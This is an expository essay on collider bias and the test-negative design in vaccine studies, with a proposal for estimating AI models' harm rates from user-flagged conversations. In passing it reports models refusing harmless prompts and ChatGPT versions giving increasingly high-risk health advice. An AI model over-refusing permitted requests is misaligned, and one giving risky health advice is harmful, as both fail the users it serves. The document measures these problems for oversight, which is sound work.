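Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it became clear that many characteristics can affect selection at once. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) used data from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. Of its 486,967 participants, 1,410 had COVID-19 test data at the time. Griffith and colleagues checked separately whether each of 2,556 characteristics was associated with having been tested, regardless of the result.

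Griffith and colleagues found an association for 811 of the characteristics, or 32%, using a threshold meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the findings. These characteristics included frailty, medication, air pollution, income and education, blood pressure, diet and psychological measures. One of the strongest associations was with a genetic marker of ancestry, which makes ethnic differences in test results hard to interpret. They warn that any of these characteristics could appear linked to infection among tested people solely because of collider bias.

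The result shows that testing was highly selective, but not how many associations with infection were false. That depends on whether the effects of each characteristic and of infection on the chance of being tested multiplied together. Griffith and colleagues consider exact multiplication highly unlikely, and they are surely right, but the British family study suggests that for many traits the departure from it can be too small to detect.

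The paper also describes a simplified version of British testing in early 2020 that closely resembles the example with two routes to review. Health workers got tested whatever their symptoms, while other people got tested only if they were ill enough to need hospital care. Among those tested, health workers would therefore seem to have milder disease, even if their work exposed them to more virus and made them sicker on average. In practice, the distortion can vary from one sample to another. An analysis of a symptom-tracking app found that users of ACE inhibitors, a blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection based on symptoms. An earlier, smaller version of the same data gave an odds ratio above four, and among users who had taken a test, the drug looked mildly protective.

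The remedies that Griffith and colleagues describe depend on what the analyst knows about the cases left out. If researchers have some data on everyone, they can estimate each person's chance of selection and give more weight to the kinds of people whom selection underrepresents. A company with logs of all its conversations has such data, though it lacks harm labels for the unreviewed ones. Outside researchers who receive just the flagged conversations can only work out how strong selection would have to be to explain a result, or calculate bounds. Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025) have since tightened these bounds in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*.

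A further check uses a negative control, a variable that cannot affect the outcome. If it is associated with the outcome among the selected cases, selection probably caused the association. For example, an AI company could show a more prominent report button to a random half of its users. The button's prominence cannot change how often the model has already produced harm, so a difference between the halves in the share of reviewed conversations that are harmful would reveal a distortion. Finding no difference would not rule out distortion involving other variables, such as the choice of model. Griffith and colleagues stress that researchers cannot prove that any method has removed collider bias, and recommend representative sampling from the start.

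Later studies suggest that weighting can help but is hard to get right. *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* (Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues, 2024) found that Black patients in a London hospital group appeared less likely to die of COVID-19 than white patients, contrary to earlier research. Weights based on national data removed this result. *Investigation of potential collider bias* (Zhang, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) followed 3.7 million residents of Denmark. A standard increase in fine-particle pollution raised the rate of death from COVID-19 by 23% in the whole population, but by only 8% among infected people and 4% among hospital patients.

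Collider bias may not explain all of that gap, because analyzing only infected people also leaves out any deaths that pollution caused by making infection more likely. After weighting, the estimate for infected people rose from 8% to 19%, close to the population figure. For nitrogen dioxide, another pollutant, weighting overcorrected, giving an estimate 19% higher than the one for the whole population.

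### Whether selection bias requires a collider

Epidemiologists disagree about what counts as selection bias. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004), by Miguel Hernán and two colleagues, traced many apparently different biases to a single structure. On this view, selection bias is collider bias, which arises when researchers restrict on or adjust for a common effect of two variables. One variable is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it.

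*Selection Bias Without Colliders* (Hernán, 2017) describes an exception, which Sander Greenland had demonstrated with data in 1977. Selecting on a variable that predicts the outcome but is unrelated to the exposure can also give a wrong answer. This happens when the exposure affects the outcome and the link between the selection variable and the outcome differs by exposure.

A company could run into this problem after randomly assigning conversations to an old or a new model. Suppose 10% of conversations are medical. The old model gives harmful answers in 4% of these and the new one in 1%, while both do so in 0.5% of all other conversations. A topic filter sends half of the medical conversations and 1% of the others to review, regardless of which model answered or whether the answer was harmful. The new model's rate of harmful answers is 73% lower than the old model's among reviewed conversations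 but only 35% lower across all traffic, because most traffic is non-medical and the two models have the same rate there.

In this case, the model does not affect whether a conversation is reviewed, so review is not a collider between model and harm. If the two models had been equally safe on every topic, the reviewed conversations would have shown no difference between them. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) criticizes the collider-based definition more generally, because it captures only the kind of selection bias that can appear when the exposure has no effect.

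Lu, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Clearer Definition of Selection Bias When Estimating Causal Effects*, proposed to unify competing definitions of selection bias by dividing it into two types. In type 1, the estimate is wrong even for the selected cases, as can happen after restriction to a collider. In type 2, the estimate is right for the selected cases, but the effect in the whole population is different. The 73% figure is an example of type 2 because it is correct for the reviewed conversations but wrong for the service as a whole.

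Separating the types is harder when the exposure itself changes who is selected. In *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, Mathur and Shpitser (2024) give the example of a study of current employees that tests a workplace programme meant to reduce sick leave. If the programme also persuades people with chronic illnesses to stay, it changes who is in the study. Similarly, a new model that refuses more requests could provoke more reports, so its reviewed conversations would differ in kind from the old model's. Mathur and Shpitser argue that the informal graphical rules of Lu and Cole's team fail for some causal structures, and offer replacements. They also note that an odds ratio can sometimes be correct even when the graph alone does not guarantee it, as in the two-stage example.

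The argument is partly about terminology. *Selection Bias Requires Selection* (Lu, Gonsalves and Westreich, 2024) distinguishes between bias caused by restricting the data to one value of a collider and bias caused by adjusting for a collider in a statistical model. Analyzing only flagged conversations restricts the data, so it counts as selection under either usage.

These definitions all concern the effect of one thing on another, so they do not cover errors in prevalence, such as the 9.2% found in both groups when the true rate was 1%. Under the broader definition used here, that error is selection bias. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, warns against assuming that a study suffers from selection bias just because its sample is not random. It cites the study of British doctors that correctly linked smoking to lung cancer. The same doctors would have been a poor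 sample for estimating how many people in Britain smoked.

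## How the test-negative design works in vaccine studies

The test-negative design works because selection for testing can distort every rate in a study without distorting an odds ratio. Researchers enrol people who seek care with the same symptoms and test all of them for one disease. They then divide the odds of past vaccination among those who test positive by the odds among those who test negative. Vaccine effectiveness, the share of illness that the vaccine prevents, is one minus this odds ratio.

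### From clinic visits to an estimate

The design suits diseases that doctors and patients cannot distinguish from other illnesses without a test. Someone with a fever and a cough may have influenza, a cold virus or something else. Clinics often test such patients anyway, so the design costs little, as *Designs for Vaccine Studies* points out.

Suppose a town has 10,000 vaccinated and 10,000 unvaccinated adults. Over one winter, 10% of the unvaccinated fall ill with influenza, and the vaccine halves that risk to 5%. Other infections with the same symptoms affect 20% of each group. With either kind of illness, 60% of vaccinated patients see a doctor, compared with 30% of unvaccinated patients. The doctors test all of them for influenza.

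| | Tested positive for influenza | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 300 | 1,200 |
| Unvaccinated | 300 | 600 |

Vaccinated people had half as many influenza illnesses but were twice as likely to go to a clinic with one, so the clinics recorded 300 influenza cases in each group. A researcher who counted only these cases would wrongly conclude that the vaccine did nothing. Other infections were equally common in both groups, but twice as many vaccinated patients came in with them, so the negative tests show the difference in care-seeking. The odds of vaccination are 300 to 300, or 1, among patients who tested positive and 1,200 to 600, or 2, among those who tested negative. The odds ratio is 0.5, which gives the correct effectiveness of 50%.

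### The dispute over restricting to tested people

Early observational studies of influenza vaccines tended to report more protection than randomized trials did. *Identification and estimation of vaccine effectiveness in the test-negative design under equi-confounding* (Boyer, Li and colleagues, 2025) recounts the usual explanation, which is that healthier adults were more likely to get vaccinated and also washed their hands more and kept their distance from others. Researchers can rarely measure such habits directly. But everyone in a test-negative study has sought care, so the vaccinated and unvaccinated participants should have more similar habits and health than the two groups do in the general population. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason many researchers believe the design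 reduces bias.

Critics object that care-seeking is a matter of degree. Restricting a study to patients would make them alike in care-seeking if people either always or never saw a doctor when ill, but someone who goes 60% of the time and someone who goes 30% can both turn up at a clinic. Critics also point out that testing is a collider, so analyzing only tested people can create false associations.

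The commentary *Test-Negative Design Reduces Confounding by Healthcare-Seeking Attitude in Case-Control Studies* argues that the design reduces confounding by care-seeking but warns against using it carelessly. Some Japanese studies used rapid influenza test results from existing medical databases. Doctors had decided whom to test, and their decisions could depend on how likely influenza seemed or whether the patient was vaccinated. If they mostly tested people with severe illness, unvaccinated people would probably be overrepresented among the positive cases, and the vaccine would look more effective than it was. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a study tests everyone who meets a fixed rule or leaves the choice to doctors and patients.

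The main attraction of the test-negative design is that it seems to handle differences in care-seeking without measuring them. Mireille Schnitzer's 2022 formal analysis required researchers to measure every important difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which would remove that advantage. Boyer and colleagues later showed that a weaker condition is enough.

### Deriving the odds ratio

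Boyer and colleagues assign each person in the population one of three outcomes. People with outcome 2 sought care and tested positive, and people with outcome 1 sought care and tested negative. Outcome 0 covers everyone who was not tested, whether they stayed well or were ill at home. The researchers initially assume that the test is perfect, that clinics test everyone who has the required symptoms, and that nobody has both kinds of illness during the study.

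Let p₁ be the share of vaccinated people who test positive and n₁ the share who test negative, with p₀ and n₀ for the unvaccinated. In the town, p₁ is 3%, n₁ is 12%, p₀ is 3% and n₀ is 6%. An asterisk marks what a share would have been if the same vaccinated people had not had the vaccine. The aim is to find p₁ / p₁\*, the ratio of their risk of a positive test with the vaccine to their risk without it, but nobody can observe p₁\*.

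Multiplying and dividing by p₀ splits the ratio into two parts:

p₁ / p₁\* = (p₁ / p₀) × (p₀ / p₁\*)

The part p₁ / p₀ simply compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Boyer and colleagues call p₀ / p₁\* the de-biasing term because it corrects for differences between the groups that the vaccine did not cause. Without the vaccine, 10% of the town's vaccinated people would have had influenza and 60% of those would have gone to a clinic, so p₁\* is 6%. The de-biasing term is 3% / 6%, or 0.5, which corrects the misleading ratio of 1 to 0.5.

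A real study has to get this term from the people who tested negative. Assume that the differences between the groups change both kinds of illness by the same factor:

p₁\* / p₀ = n₁\* / n₀

Assume also that the vaccine has no effect on test-negative illness, so that n₁\* equals n₁. The de-biasing term is then n₀ / n₁, and

p₁ / p₁\* = (p₁ / p₀) × (n₀ / n₁) = (p₁ / n₁) / (p₀ / n₀)

Both p₁ and n₁ are counts divided by the number of vaccinated people in the town, so that number cancels when one is divided by the other. The number of unvaccinated people cancels in the same way. Only the four clinic counts remain, and they give an odds ratio of (300 / 1,200) / (300 / 600) = 0.5.

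The method resembles "difference in differences", which economists use to study policies. They take the gap between two groups after a policy begins and subtract the gap that existed before. This method uses the gap in test-negative illness in place of the earlier gap, and divides by it instead of subtracting it.

### What the assumptions require

Vaccination must not change a person's risk of the other infections or whether they seek care when ill. If the town's vaccine also prevented 20% of the other illnesses, the number of vaccinated people testing negative would fall to 960 and the estimate would drop from 50% to 37.5%. Boyer and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the estimate measured the vaccine's effect on the target disease relative to its effect on the others. They cite conflicting evidence on whether influenza vaccines give short-term protection against other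 infections.

The assumption of an equal factor is called equi-confounding, and it covers both illness and testing. Any unmeasured difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people must change the risk of the two kinds of illness by the same factor. It must also change an ill person's chance of being tested by the same factor, whichever illness they have. If the town's vaccinated people washed their hands often enough to halve their risk of every respiratory infection, the clinics would see 150 of them with influenza and 600 with something else, and the estimate would still be 50%. But if they took a precaution that halved only their risk of influenza, the estimate would be 75%.

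Equal selection for testing is more plausible when patients don't know what they have, so researchers screen for a well-defined set of symptoms and prefer settings where people cannot get a test elsewhere. Equal confounding is more plausible when the other infections spread like the target disease and cause similar symptoms. This assumption can fail if there is also a vaccine for some of those infections, because people who get one vaccine often get others. Researchers can solve this by recording both vaccines and adjusting for the one against the other infection.

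Boyer and colleagues state equi-confounding in terms of odds ratios, each of which compares one of the tested outcomes with outcome 0. The terms for outcome 0 are the same in both, so they cancel and leave the simple ratios used above. The result therefore holds for common diseases as well as rare ones.

The derivation also requires the groups to overlap in age and other recorded characteristics. Vaccinated people who test positive must have counterparts among unvaccinated people who test positive. Within each vaccination group, people who test positive must also have counterparts among those who test negative. If every patient over 80 were vaccinated, for example, the study could not estimate protection at that age.

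Yu and Jewell (2025), in *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources*, add that researchers should recruit test-negative patients only while the target disease is circulating, since at other times those patients could not have caught it. Researchers should also keep a test-negative patient as a control even if that patient tests positive at another point in the study.

Boyer and colleagues simulated populations of 15,000 people, 1,000 times per scenario, to see what happens when the assumptions fail. When an unmeasured trait affected both illnesses and testing in the way the assumptions allow, the test-negative estimate was correct, but an ordinary comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the full population, without data on that trait, was wrong. When the trait affected the two illnesses unequally, or affected testing unequally, the test-negative estimate was also wrong.

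Researchers can't check equi-confounding using data from tested people alone, but they can calculate how much a given violation would matter. If unmeasured differences raised vaccinated people's risk of a positive test by 25% more than their risk of a negative one, researchers would divide the odds ratio of 0.5 by 1.25 to get 0.4, which means the true effectiveness would be 60%.

### A relative risk among the vaccinated

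The derivation reconstructs what would have happened to vaccinated people without the vaccine, so it estimates how well the vaccine worked for them, not how well it would have worked for people who never had it. The two effects are the same if the vaccine protects everyone equally. If it works better in young adults but mostly older people take it, the estimate will be lower than the effect of vaccinating the whole town.

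The estimate also applies only to illness that brings people to a clinic. Yu and Jewell explain that a vaccine can prevent infection and can also stop an infected person from becoming ill enough to need care. A vaccine that halved both risks would prevent 75% of the illness seen in clinics, but a test-negative study of people with symptoms could not separate the two effects.

Data on tested people alone are also not enough to estimate anyone's absolute risk, just as reviewed conversations alone are not enough to estimate the prevalence. The town's clinics would have recorded the same four counts if the town had been ten times larger and each illness a tenth as common. The odds ratio would still be 0.5, but the vaccine would spare one vaccinated person in 200 from influenza that winter, instead of one in 20. Boyer and colleagues note that researchers with records for the whole population,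 including people who were never tested, can estimate absolute risks of medically attended illness under the same assumptions.

### Comparisons with randomized trials

A randomized trial's result can serve as a benchmark because chance decides who gets the vaccine. In 2018, researchers in Malawi randomly assigned 27,882 children to a typhoid vaccine or a meningitis vaccine and took blood cultures from those who later came to clinics with a fever. Liang, Driscoll and colleagues (2022), in *Typhoid conjugate vaccine effectiveness in Malawi*, reanalyzed the trial as if they had data on only the 6,218 children with at least one culture.

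Among the 97 children who tested positive for typhoid, 16 had received the typhoid vaccine and 81 the meningitis vaccine. Among children with a negative test, the numbers were 3,087 and 3,079. The odds ratio is 0.197, which gives an effectiveness of 80.3% (95% confidence interval 66.2% to 88.5%). The trial's result, based on all the children, was 80.4% (66.4% to 88.5%). Some children tested positive at one time and negative at another, and excluding them from the controls changed the estimate only to 80.5%.

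The close match could not show whether the design corrects for differences in care-seeking, because the trial had no such differences to correct. Chance had assigned the vaccines, so both groups should have been equally inclined to seek care, and the negative tests split almost evenly between them. Dividing by a ratio so close to 1 could hardly change the result. The comparison does provide strong evidence that the typhoid vaccine had no effect on other fevers, an effect Liang and colleagues estimated at −0.4%, with an interval from −4.9% to 3.9%.

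Blood cultures miss many typhoid cases, and each missed case is counted as a control. Few of the controls in Malawi were likely to be missed cases, because only 101 of the 8,161 cultures were positive. Even if the cultures had missed half of all typhoid cases, only about 100 of the 8,060 negative results would have been wrong.

A trial in Bangladesh tested the correction for care-seeking. Researchers randomly assigned 150 neighbourhoods of Dhaka to a typhoid vaccine or a Japanese encephalitis vaccine, and families then chose whether to accept it. About two-thirds of the 62,025 eligible children received the vaccine they were offered. *The validity of test-negative design for assessment of typhoid conjugate vaccine protection* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared children who had received the typhoid vaccine with children who had not, within the 75 neighbourhoods that offered it.

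| Method | Estimated effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Randomized comparison | 89% (81% to 93%) |
| Test-negative design | 88% (79% to 93%) |
| Following all the children | 79% (70% to 86%) |
| Traditional case-control study, median of 1,000 simulations | 70% |

Results for the Japanese encephalitis vaccine help explain why following all the children gave too low a figure. In the neighbourhoods that offered it, the recorded typhoid rate was 1.98 times as high in vaccinated children as in unvaccinated children. That vaccine should have no effect on typhoid, so a more likely explanation is that families who accepted a vaccine were also more likely to take a feverish child to a clinic, where a blood culture could detect typhoid. The test-negative analysis found no significant association between the Japanese encephalitis vaccine and typhoid.

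This is better evidence for the design than the Malawi result, although it comes from only 67 positive cultures and its interval is wide enough to include a bias of several percentage points. The clinics also took blood from every enrolled patient with a fever, whereas doctors in countries where typhoid is common normally order cultures only when they suspect typhoid. Feng and colleagues warn that this selective testing could introduce collider bias.

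*Validity of influenza vaccine effectiveness calculations using a test-negative design in Thailand* (Zeno, Praphasiri and colleagues, 2026) checked the design without a trial for comparison, using data from 4,709 patients at six hospitals. Surveillance officers enrolled the first patients each day who met criteria for symptoms and age, and laboratories tested every sample for 23 respiratory pathogens. The usual method gave a vaccine effectiveness of 36.9% (13.5% to 53.9%).

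Zeno and colleagues then searched for missing vaccination records, excluded patients who had been ill for more than five days, and limited the controls to people with another identified virus. These changes raised the estimate to between 38.8% and 42.8%. Vaccinated patients had made a median of eight health care visits in the previous year, compared with four for unvaccinated patients, so care-seeking differed between the groups. Adjusting for the number of visits lowered the estimate to 32.4%.

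Zeno and colleagues also calculated the influenza vaccine's effectiveness against rhinovirus, a common cause of colds, which should be zero. It was −14.4%, with an interval from −55.4% to 15.8%. They conclude that their findings support Thailand's method. The results are reassuring about errors in the records, but only 328 patients were vaccinated, and the rhinovirus interval is wide enough to allow for a substantial bias.

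### Testing people without symptoms

The design was harder to apply to COVID-19, because many people got tested for reasons other than feeling ill. In one study of face masks in California, people with symptoms accounted for 77.9% of the positive tests but only 16.7% of the negative ones. Others had taken a test for work, school, travel or a medical procedure, or out of curiosity.

The controls should not include healthy people, because their numbers don't reflect how often each group seeks care when ill. If the town's hospital screened 2,000 healthy staff who all had to be vaccinated, the number of vaccinated people testing negative would rise from 1,200 to 3,200, and the estimated effectiveness would rise from 50% to 81%. If the extra tests instead came from 2,000 healthy unvaccinated people who needed one to travel, the odds ratio would rise to 2.17, and the vaccine would seem to more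 than double the risk of influenza.

In *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies*, Sullivan, Khvorov and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 66 studies of COVID-19 vaccines. In 41 of them, participants had to have particular symptoms or meet other clinical criteria. These studies gave a pooled effectiveness of 81% against illness that led to medical care, compared with 87% in the 25 studies without such criteria. Against severe disease, the figures were 87% and 93%.

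The studies also differed in other ways, such as the vaccine used and the dominant variant of the virus. Before Sullivan and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the odds ratio for medically attended illness was 1.44 times as high in the studies with clinical criteria as in those without. After adjustment it was 1.17 times as high, and the interval of 0.95 to 1.46 was consistent with no difference. For severe disease, the adjusted figure was 1.48 (1.08 to 2.04), so the evidence that missing criteria inflated the results is clearer there. In Sullivan and colleagues' simulations, the most likely cause of inflated estimates was a large number of healthy vaccinated people among the negatives.

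Vaccination can also affect how often people get tested. Kuitunen and colleagues found much lower testing rates among vaccinated people in *COVID‐19 vaccination status and testing rates in Finland*, and concluded that a test-negative study would have overestimated protection against infection. The lower rate would not bias the estimate if it applied equally to infected and uninfected people, so the size of the bias depends on which vaccinated people skipped the test. Kuitunen and colleagues recommend that studies report testing rates, and consider the design most suitable for outcomes that do not depend on a patient's behaviour, such as admission to intensive care.

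### Separating the reasons for testing

Leaving out everyone without symptoms is a valid solution, but it can discard most of the data. In *Test-negative designs with various reasons for testing*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose separate analyses for people tested because of symptoms, mandatory screening, or contact with a known case.

Researchers need the usual odds ratio when people are tested because of symptoms. Under mandatory screening, an outside rule determines who is tested, regardless of infection, so researchers can simply compare the share infected among vaccinated and unvaccinated people with similar characteristics. The same comparison works for contact tracing, but the result describes only people exposed to a known case.

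Yu and colleagues illustrate the danger of pooling people tested for different reasons with an invented population in which the vaccine prevents 39% of infections. Some people get tested for symptoms, and others through a screening programme that covers more vaccinated than unvaccinated people. A third group is infected vaccinated people tested for some other reason. They report a pooled effectiveness estimate of −2%. The probabilities they list give about −21%, but either figure would wrongly suggest that the vaccine doesn't work.

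Yu and colleagues also tried the method on health records from the University of Michigan for the second half of 2021. Vaccine effectiveness was 77% among 1,087 people tested for symptoms and 33% among 22,106 people tested after contact with a case. Pooling the two groups gave 40%, close to the figure for the much larger contact group. The records did not include the reason for each test, so the researchers inferred it from symptoms and billing codes. They present the numbers only as a demonstration.

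If the separate estimates agree, researchers can average them to gain precision. Yu and Jewell developed this approach for a planned Ebola vaccine study in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which would have tested patients with symptoms and then the close contacts of every confirmed case. The outbreak ended before the study was complete. Testing contacts measures protection against infection, while testing patients measures protection against illness. Averaging the two estimates therefore makes sense only if the vaccine works equally well in both groups and doesn't reduce symptoms in people who become infected. The method also relies on accurate records of why each person took a test, and some people have more than one reason.

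### Testing at home before seeking care

Equal selection is plausible when patients don't know whether they have influenza, but with a home test they can find out before deciding whether to visit a clinic. Suppose half of the town's vaccinated people test themselves when ill, none of the unvaccinated do, and anyone who tests positive for influenza stays at home. The clinics then see 150 vaccinated influenza patients instead of 300, and the estimate rises from 50% to 75%. A strict symptom definition does not correct this, because every patient in the study still has symptoms.

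In *The potential bias introduced into COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies* (2025), Lanièce Delaunay, Nunes and colleagues simulated this problem for European doctors' practices. Each simulated population contained 60,000 people with respiratory symptoms. Between 10% and 30% of the unvaccinated tested themselves, and vaccinated people were up to 2.5 times as likely to do so. A positive or negative result could multiply a person's chance of seeing a doctor by anywhere from 0.5 to 2.

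When only one of the two self-test results affected whether people saw a doctor, the estimated effectiveness could be wrong by up to 12 percentage points in one direction and 18 in the other. These errors occurred when true effectiveness was 20% and self-testing was most common. When true effectiveness was 60%, the largest errors were 6 and 9 points. The error reached 45 points when one result doubled the chance of a visit and the other halved it. There was no bias when both results changed the chance equally.

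The larger errors occur only when many people self-test, which is plausible. Lanièce Delaunay and colleagues cite an estimate that 73% of people with respiratory symptoms in the Netherlands used self-tests in 2022. It is less certain how strongly vaccination affects self-testing and how the results affect whether people see a doctor.

Adjusting for whether each patient had used a self-test removed the bias in the simulations. The town example shows why. Among people who did not self-test, the clinics see 150 vaccinated and 300 unvaccinated patients with influenza, and 600 from each group with other illnesses, which gives the correct vaccine effectiveness of 50%.

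This remedy assumes that vaccinated and unvaccinated people respond the same way to a given test result. If vaccinated people are more likely than unvaccinated people to stay at home after a positive test, adjusting for self-testing is not enough. Researchers would then need to know how likely each group is to see a doctor after each result, and give more weight to the kinds of patients who tend to stay away. They can't learn those likelihoods from the patients who came, so Lanièce Delaunay and colleagues recommend separate studies of the wider population, including people who fell ill and never saw a doctor.

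## Whether the test-negative logic carries over to flagged conversations

Chatbot users have already seen the output when they decide whether to flag it, just as people who test themselves at home know the result when they decide whether to report it. Flagged conversations therefore lack the main safeguard of test-negative vaccine studies, where patients seek care before they know their diagnosis. The design's arithmetic can still work without this safeguard, but its assumptions have to be justified differently.

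### Matching the parts

An AI company could use the design to compare two versions of a model. Most parts of a vaccine study then have a counterpart.

| Vaccine study | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|
| Vaccinated or unvaccinated | New or old model version |
| Seeking care and getting tested | Report or flag, followed by review |
| Positive test | Reviewed and harmful |
| Negative test | Reviewed and harmless |
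| Not tested | Not reviewed |

Influenza and a cold can feel the same to a patient. Flagged conversations have no clear counterpart to these shared symptoms, because a dangerous answer and an unhelpful one often look quite different to a user.

No published study appears to have applied the test-negative design to AI conversations, so using it there is an untested proposal. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing method, which finds groups that a system harms more than others by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average, it must suffer harm at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4, times as often as the average.

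The limit of 1.25 is an assumption, and Dai and colleagues note that one cannot tell from reports alone how often people file true and false ones. The test-negative design doesn't need such a limit, because it uses the harmless reviewed conversations to estimate how reporting differs between groups, but it does need other assumptions.

### The same counts at different prevalences

Suppose an old model and a new one each handle a million conversations in a month. Reviewers judge 5,195 conversations from the old model and 10,195 from the new one, and find 200 harmful ones in each set. At least two very different situations could produce these counts.

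| | World A, old model | World A, new model | World B, old model | World B, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of review if harmful (a) | 20% | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of review if harmless (b, rounded) | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Harmful and reviewed | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless and reviewed | 4,995 | 9,995 | 4,995 | 9,995 |

Switching models prevents 500 harmful conversations per million in World A and 5,000 in World B. The four review counts are the same in both worlds, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two. The design therefore cannot estimate prevalence, even if all its assumptions hold.

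### Recovering the ratio

In both worlds, the new model causes harm half as often as the old one, but its users report twice as often. Comparing only the confirmed cases, 200 for each model, would show no improvement. The odds of harm among reviewed conversations are 200 to 4,995 for the old model and 200 to 9,995 for the new one. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.5, which matches the true ratio.

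The calculation works because the number of harmless conversations reviewed doubled along with users' readiness to report. In World A, a harmful conversation is 40 times as likely as a harmless one to reach review under either model, so selection does not distort the odds ratio.

Total reports would be even more misleading than confirmed cases. The new model accounts for half the traffic but 66% of the reviewed conversations. If an analyst treated all of these as reports and applied the method of Dai and colleagues with a limit of 1.25, the new model would seem to cause at least 6% more harm than the average of the two models, when it actually causes a third less. The limit is wrong here because the new model attracts about twice the average number of reports per harmful conversation, but the analyst could not tell that from the totals.

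A company that knows its traffic can see that b doubled but cannot see a. The test-negative calculation in effect assumes that a doubled too. Outside researchers can make the same calculation without traffic figures if they have the four review counts.

### Turning the ratio into a rate

An independent audit of the old model would provide the missing prevalence. If a random sample showed that 0.1% of the old model's conversations were harmful, that would rule out World B, and multiplying that rate by 0.5 would give 0.05% for the new model. For common harms, the analyst would have to multiply the odds instead and convert the result back to a percentage.

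The anchored rate combines the uncertainty of the odds ratio and the audited rate. With 200 harmful reviews per model, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 0.41 to 0.61. If the audit finds 20 harmful conversations among 20,000, the interval for the new model's rate is about 0.03% to 0.08%. A separate audit of 20,000 of the new model's conversations would find about 10 harmful ones on average and give a slightly wider interval, but it would not depend on any assumption about reporting. All these intervals would be wider if a few users accounted for many of the harmful conversations.

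The audit must use the same rubric and unit as the reviews. The odds ratio is meant to isolate the effect of the model, so multiplying it by the old model's audited rate estimates how often the new model would cause harm in the old model's traffic. If the new model attracts users who ask riskier questions, its actual rate will be higher than this estimate.

### When the new model changes harmless complaints

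Suppose the new model also refuses more legitimate requests, and annoyed users report these refusals, raising b from 1% to 2%. Reviewers still see 200 harmful conversations from the new model, but now 19,990 harmless ones. The odds ratio falls to 0.25, and the anchored rate falls to 0.025%. The new model appears four times as safe as the old one when it is only twice as safe, entirely because of the additional reports of refusals.

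Vaccine studies have the same problem when a vaccine affects the other illnesses. Boyer and colleagues showed that the odds ratio then measures the vaccine's effect on the target illness relative to its effect on the others. Here the new model halves harm and doubles the rate of harmless complaints on top of the general increase in reporting, so the odds ratio is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25.

The error can also hide an improvement. If the new model were so agreeable that b stayed at 0.5% while a rose to 40%, the odds ratio would be 1.

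Refusal rates differ between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models refused between 1.5% and 2.8% of harmless English test prompts. If users reported a fifth of such refusals, that 1.3-point gap alone would add 0.26 percentage points to b, which was 0.5% for the old model. Refusals may be rarer in ordinary traffic than in a test set. The study also found more refusals of harmless prompts in Indic languages than in English in all 20 comparisons, so a new model launched first in India could attract more harmless complaints for that reason.

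### Equal shifts in reporting

The odds ratio remains valid if the new model changes how readily people report, provided that a and b change by the same factor. Boyer and colleagues prove a similar result for vaccines. If vaccination makes people less likely to get tested when ill, the odds ratio still gives the vaccine's effect on symptomatic illness, as long as the reduction is the same for both kinds of illness.

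A dengue trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, used a test-negative design. Researchers randomly chose 12 of 24 areas and released mosquitoes there carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue. Residents knew whether their area was treated, so those in treated areas might have worried less about a fever and stayed at home. *Randomization Inference for Cluster-Randomized Test-Negative Designs with Application to Dengue Studies* (Wang, Dufault and colleagues, 2022) explains why this need not bias the result. The controls were patients with other illnesses that also cause fever. Since patients could not tell which illness they had, any change in care-seeking should have affected dengue patients and controls equally.

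Wang and colleagues contrast this with a study that uses patients with broken legs as controls. Someone with dengue might stay at home because of news about the mosquitoes, but someone with a broken leg would still seek care. Counting broken legs therefore wouldn't show how care-seeking had changed among people with dengue.

Some harmless reports are like the broken legs, because the user knows exactly what went wrong. An equal shift is still plausible if its cause is unrelated to the responses' content, such as an influx of users who report everything more readily. It is much less plausible if the new model's harms are harder to notice. Suppose users of the new model report only 20% of its harmful conversations instead of 40%, because its bad advice sounds more convincing. Reviewers would see 100 harmful conversations, and the odds ratio would again be 0.25.

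A new report button can also break the assumption. In the earlier example of a more prominent button, reviewers saw 200 harmful and 9,990 harmless conversations from a model whose behaviour had not changed. World A's new model, which is twice as safe, produces 200 and 9,995. The counts differ by only five harmless conversations, so no analyst could use them to tell a real improvement from a new button.

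### Comparable users and random assignment

The two models' users must also bring similar conversations, or any differences must change harm and harmless complaints by the same factor. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, illustrate how hard this is to ensure. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and used an AI judge to score 15,555 health conversations for risk. In all four countries, the share rated high-risk rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, going from 10.9% to 28.9% in India.

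However, newer models served later conversations, and the high-risk rate depended heavily on what people asked. Between 33% and 48% of conversations about symptoms or the care of a condition were high-risk, compared with 8–12% of those seeking general health information. Suppose the rates are 40% and 10% for every model. A model whose users ask the riskier questions half the time would have a high-risk rate of 25%, while one whose users ask them a fifth of the time would have 16%.

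Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the same ordering of models after adjusting for country and type of question. Among 240 people who had used both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 for health questions, 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1. Comparing the same people removes fixed differences between users, but their questions and circumstances may have changed over time. The researchers therefore claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded.

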